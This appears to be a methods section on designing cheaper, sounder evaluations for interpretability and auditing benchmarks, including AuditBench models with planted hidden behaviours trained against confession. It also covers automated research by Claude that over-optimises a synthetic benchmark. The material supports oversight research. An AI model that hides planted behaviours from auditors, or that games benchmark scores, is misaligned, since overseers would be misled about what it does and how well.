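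## Smaller pipelines and what reviewers ask for

Finding out why methods tie takes many experiments, because testing each possible cause means changing one step and holding the others fixed. Running the full benchmark for every experiment often takes too much compute. A smaller pipeline, with fewer models, fewer runs or a score that is faster to compute, makes these experiments feasible, but its results may differ from the full benchmark's.

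### What reviewers and readers ask for

The requests below come from one published conference review and several online discussions, so they can't show which requests are most common.

The NeurIPS reviewer who blamed the benchmark for ROAR's bunched scores wanted to know the cause. Heap and colleagues' work on random networks got a similar reaction. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automated interpretation pipeline partly explained them. Testing this would require varying the explainer and the scorer while keeping the trained and random networks fixed. The abstract of the ICLR version instead recommends routine random baselines and measures of abstractness. These can show that a score is uninformative, but not which step of the pipeline made it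 so.

A critic of earlier work on editing models with SAEs asked for stronger baselines, namely edits chosen in advance and a comparison with other editing methods. The critic acknowledged that a fair comparison would be hard because SAEs need so much computation upfront.

Readers also questioned *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, which describes an automated search on the artificial SynthSAEBench data. One asked for several versions of the data, with different correlations and feature frequencies, to see whether the best settings carried over. The author planned to do this next and suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for one dataset. Another reader thought that many gains from automated research were noise, because AI systems can try far more ideas than people can. The author largely agreed and advised against relying on the improvements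 without testing them on SAEs for real language models.

None of these readers asked for more seeds or human checks, although Chanin's audit shows how much the winner can depend on the seed. Meeting such requests multiplies the work. Training a new SAE and the three random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues recommend, with three seeds each, takes 12 runs instead of one.

### What a full run costs

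To score one AuditBench tool, the agent investigates 56 models 16 times each. At 25,000 tokens per run, these 896 runs take 22.4 million tokens, not counting the tool's output or the test models' replies. Running all 13 configurations takes about 291 million.

Finding a fault late can mean running every experiment twice. Faulty KTO training data taught some AuditBench models to write the user's next message, which affected 20.3% of the 11,060 transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues checked. Nearly all the affected transcripts came from KTO models, and the team then repeated every experiment. If half of the transcripts came from KTO models, about 40% of those contained the fault, and ten transcripts from different KTO models would have included at least one example about 99% of the time. Reading ten such transcripts before the full run could therefore have saved most of the repeated work.

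The team checked the repair with a much smaller test, in which they sampled the worst-affected model 200 times on each of 20 prompts. The share of responses with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

Chanin's audit scored more than 200 SAE snapshots on the full suite. For the test with damaged SAEs, Chanin saved computation by using three datasets for sparse probing, one for SCR, and 200 latents instead of 1,000 for automated interpretation. This changed both the scores and their noise. The undamaged SAE's SCR score at *N* = 10 was 0.208, compared with 0.287 on the full suite. The standard deviations for SCR and automated interpretation were about three times as large, although these estimates come from only three and five runs. Comparisons within the reduced test are still valid because every SAE went through the same test, but it would be a mistake to compare these scores with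 published results from the full suite.

Some evaluations are cheap enough to repeat in full. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, 1,000 latents would cost roughly $1 to $6, so there is little reason to run only one seed.

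### Where to cut

Cutting runs per model reduces precision less than cutting models does, because runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. The table applies the earlier standard-error formula to the default agent's 35.5% success rate, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same model.

| Runs per model | Total runs | Tokens | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 896 | 22.4 million | 4.7 points |
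| 4 | 224 | 5.6 million | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 112 | 2.8 million | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 56 | 1.4 million | 6.4 points |

Running each model four times instead of 16 cuts the total number of runs to a quarter and raises the standard error by only about 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, the increase would be 26%. Keeping all 16 runs per model but testing only 14 models would also cut the total to a quarter, but it would double the standard error.

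A smaller task can make differences easier to see. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples from 3 to 50. On models without explanations, cutting the examples from ten to three raised the lead of relevance patching (RelP) over the baseline from 4.7 points to about 10, because the reader could infer less of the rule from the examples alone. If the noise per model stayed the same, detecting the larger gap would take about a fifth as many models. The methods ranked in a consistent order at every number of examples.

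### How AuditBench tuned its tools

Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing tools. These cover six of the 14 behaviours, each planted once with conversations and once with documents. All 12 received the SFT version of the training against confession.

The team judged each tool's output with the strong-evidence test instead of running the agent. They tried nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering SAE latents and 15 thresholds for the logit lens. For each steering strength, they asked each of the 12 models 20 questions, which gives 240 responses if each question was asked once. Full agent runs for all 35 settings would have used 784 million tokens.

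This proxy needed some human correction because stronger steering increased the share of responses that counted as evidence but made the responses less coherent. The team therefore chose intermediate strengths, which made the tool more usable than choosing by the proxy alone would have.

The proxy also didn't test how the agent would react, so it couldn't detect a tool-to-agent gap. The team dropped steering towards personas, such as a pirate or a paranoid character, because honesty steering did better on the proxy. In the full runs, honesty steering did worse than ordinary chat, and nobody knows whether the discarded personas would have done better or worse.

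Another problem is that the published averages include the development models. For example, the SAE tool succeeded on the development model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but the team had tuned the SAE filter partly on that model.

The same overlap complicates the comparison between training methods. White-box tools helped on average only on document-trained models with SFT, and 6 of those 14 models were in the development set. Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the conversation-trained models with SFT also included six development models and showed almost no gain. But the development set contained no KTO models, on which the white-box tools did worse than ordinary chat. Because the paper reports results for each model, recalculating the averages without the six development behaviours would show how much of the pattern remains without any new runs.

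### Pando's automated search

Zhong and colleagues tested whether a cheap benchmark could support a long search for better methods. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the system that reads Pando's models. The agent tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for about $600, or roughly 20 minutes and $8 each. The researchers managed the process and gave general encouragement but did not suggest methods.

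The agent developed its variants only on car-buying models without explanations. The researchers checked each improved version on the other two decisions and on models with false explanations. The final version combined RelP with program-generated candidate rules, more structured checking of those rules and a more compact presentation of the data. The table shows its gains over RelP in percentage points.

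| Test models | Accuracy | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Car buying, used for development | +2.0 | +4.9 |
| Other two decisions | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Models with false explanations | +0.8 | +1.9 |

The gains were smaller on models that the agent had not used for development. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the best of many attempts. If 78 useless variants each had an independent random error of 1 point, the best would appear to improve accuracy by about 2.4 points, more than the final version gained on the car models. Lucky selection cannot explain the gains on the other models, but most of the confidence intervals overlap, so these gains are uncertain too. The researchers also checked the other models repeatedly. If those checks influenced what the agent tried next, a fair final test would have needed a third set of models.

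The agent discarded more than 45 failed attempts, including some based on SAE features, attention weights and hidden states. These had to improve a system that already used gradients, so their failure suggests that these signals added little to what gradients provide. The signals may still be informative on their own.

### Near-perfect scores on artificial data

The search on SynthSAEBench produced larger gains. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports that Claude raised the firing score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. That matched the score of ordinary probes trained with the correct labels, which the author had regarded as the ceiling. Bart Bussmann, who helped develop Matryoshka SAEs, ran a similar search and reached 0.989 with a different method, which tests whether removing each active latent would make the reconstruction worse.

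These scores leave almost no room to distinguish further improvements on this dataset. They also don't show which of the two methods would work better on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because a design that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This justifies rejecting designs that fail the benchmark, but choosing between designs that pass requires testing them on real models.

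A small test can also mislead if it differs from the full one in a way that matters. If Heap and colleagues had tested only the smallest Pythia model, their results would have suggested that automated interpretation passes the random-network control.

### Checking a proxy against the full score

A researcher can test a proxy by scoring several methods with both the proxy and the full evaluation and comparing the rankings. Pando's published results allow such a check. Field F1 needs only the rule that the reader infers, so it avoids the 90 further predictions that accuracy requires for each model. Across the eight procedures that use the language-model reader, including the baseline and the model's own explanation, the two metrics have these rank correlations:

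- 0.85 on models without explanations;
- 0.98 on models with truthful explanations;
- 0.90 on models with false explanations.

F1 is therefore a good proxy for finding the strongest methods on Pando, but much less useful for ordering the weak ones. Excluding RelP, plain gradients and the model's own explanation lowers the first correlation to about 0.4, as expected when the remaining scores differ mainly by noise. The correlations may be somewhat too high because both metrics use the same inferred rules and so share some errors.

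F1 and accuracy rank the methods in the same order, but RelP's lead is much larger on F1, especially for the deepest trees. A researcher who relied on F1 would choose the right method but greatly overestimate how much it improves predictions.

### A staged design

The following hypothetical plan combines these checks for a researcher who wants to compare 40 versions of an auditing tool on models like AuditBench's. The researcher first splits the models by behaviour, because four models, one for each combination of training, share each behaviour. Six behaviours provide 24 models for development. The other eight provide 32 models that nobody uses until the end.

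| Stage | Models | What the researcher tests | Agent runs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 24 for development | All 40 versions, with the proxy only | 0 | Few |
| Calibration | The same 24 | 8 versions, 4 runs per model | 768 | 19.2 million |
| Confirmation | 32 untouched | The winner and the baseline, 8 runs per model | 512 | 12.8 million |

The agent runs take 32 million tokens in total. Full AuditBench runs for all 40 versions would take 896 million.

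Before screening, the researcher runs the pipeline on a case with a published score and reads a few raw transcripts. Chanin compared nine scores for one SAE with the official SAEBench results. Eight were within 0.012, and the ninth, SCR at *N* = 500, was 0.042 lower, which is within the noise from changing its random seed. A larger difference would have suggested a software fault before it affected any comparison.

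For calibration, the researcher chooses the four versions with the highest proxy scores and four others spread over the rest of the range. Testing only the top four would reveal little about the proxy, since two rankings of four match perfectly by chance one time in 24. With eight versions, a rank correlation of at least 0.74 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If the correlation is below 0.74, the researcher runs the agent once per development model for each version instead of using the proxy to choose a winner. That would take 960 runs, or 24 million tokens.

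The researcher also writes down the stopping rule before starting, such as ending the search after 40 versions whatever the results. Stopping as soon as a result looks significant makes false discoveries more likely. If someone tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, a useless tool will pass about 14% of the time.

Confirmation compares the winner with the baseline on each untouched model. If the difference has a standard deviation of 30 points across models, the standard error of the average is 30 / √32, or about 5.3 points. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 15 points. It would probably detect an improvement as large as that of scaffolded text completion, but probably not the 7-point average gain of white-box tools on document-trained models with SFT. Detecting gains that small requires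 more models, and supporting a claim about new behaviours requires more than eight behaviours. If the winner fails, the researcher can return to development, but the next confirmation needs a new set of models.
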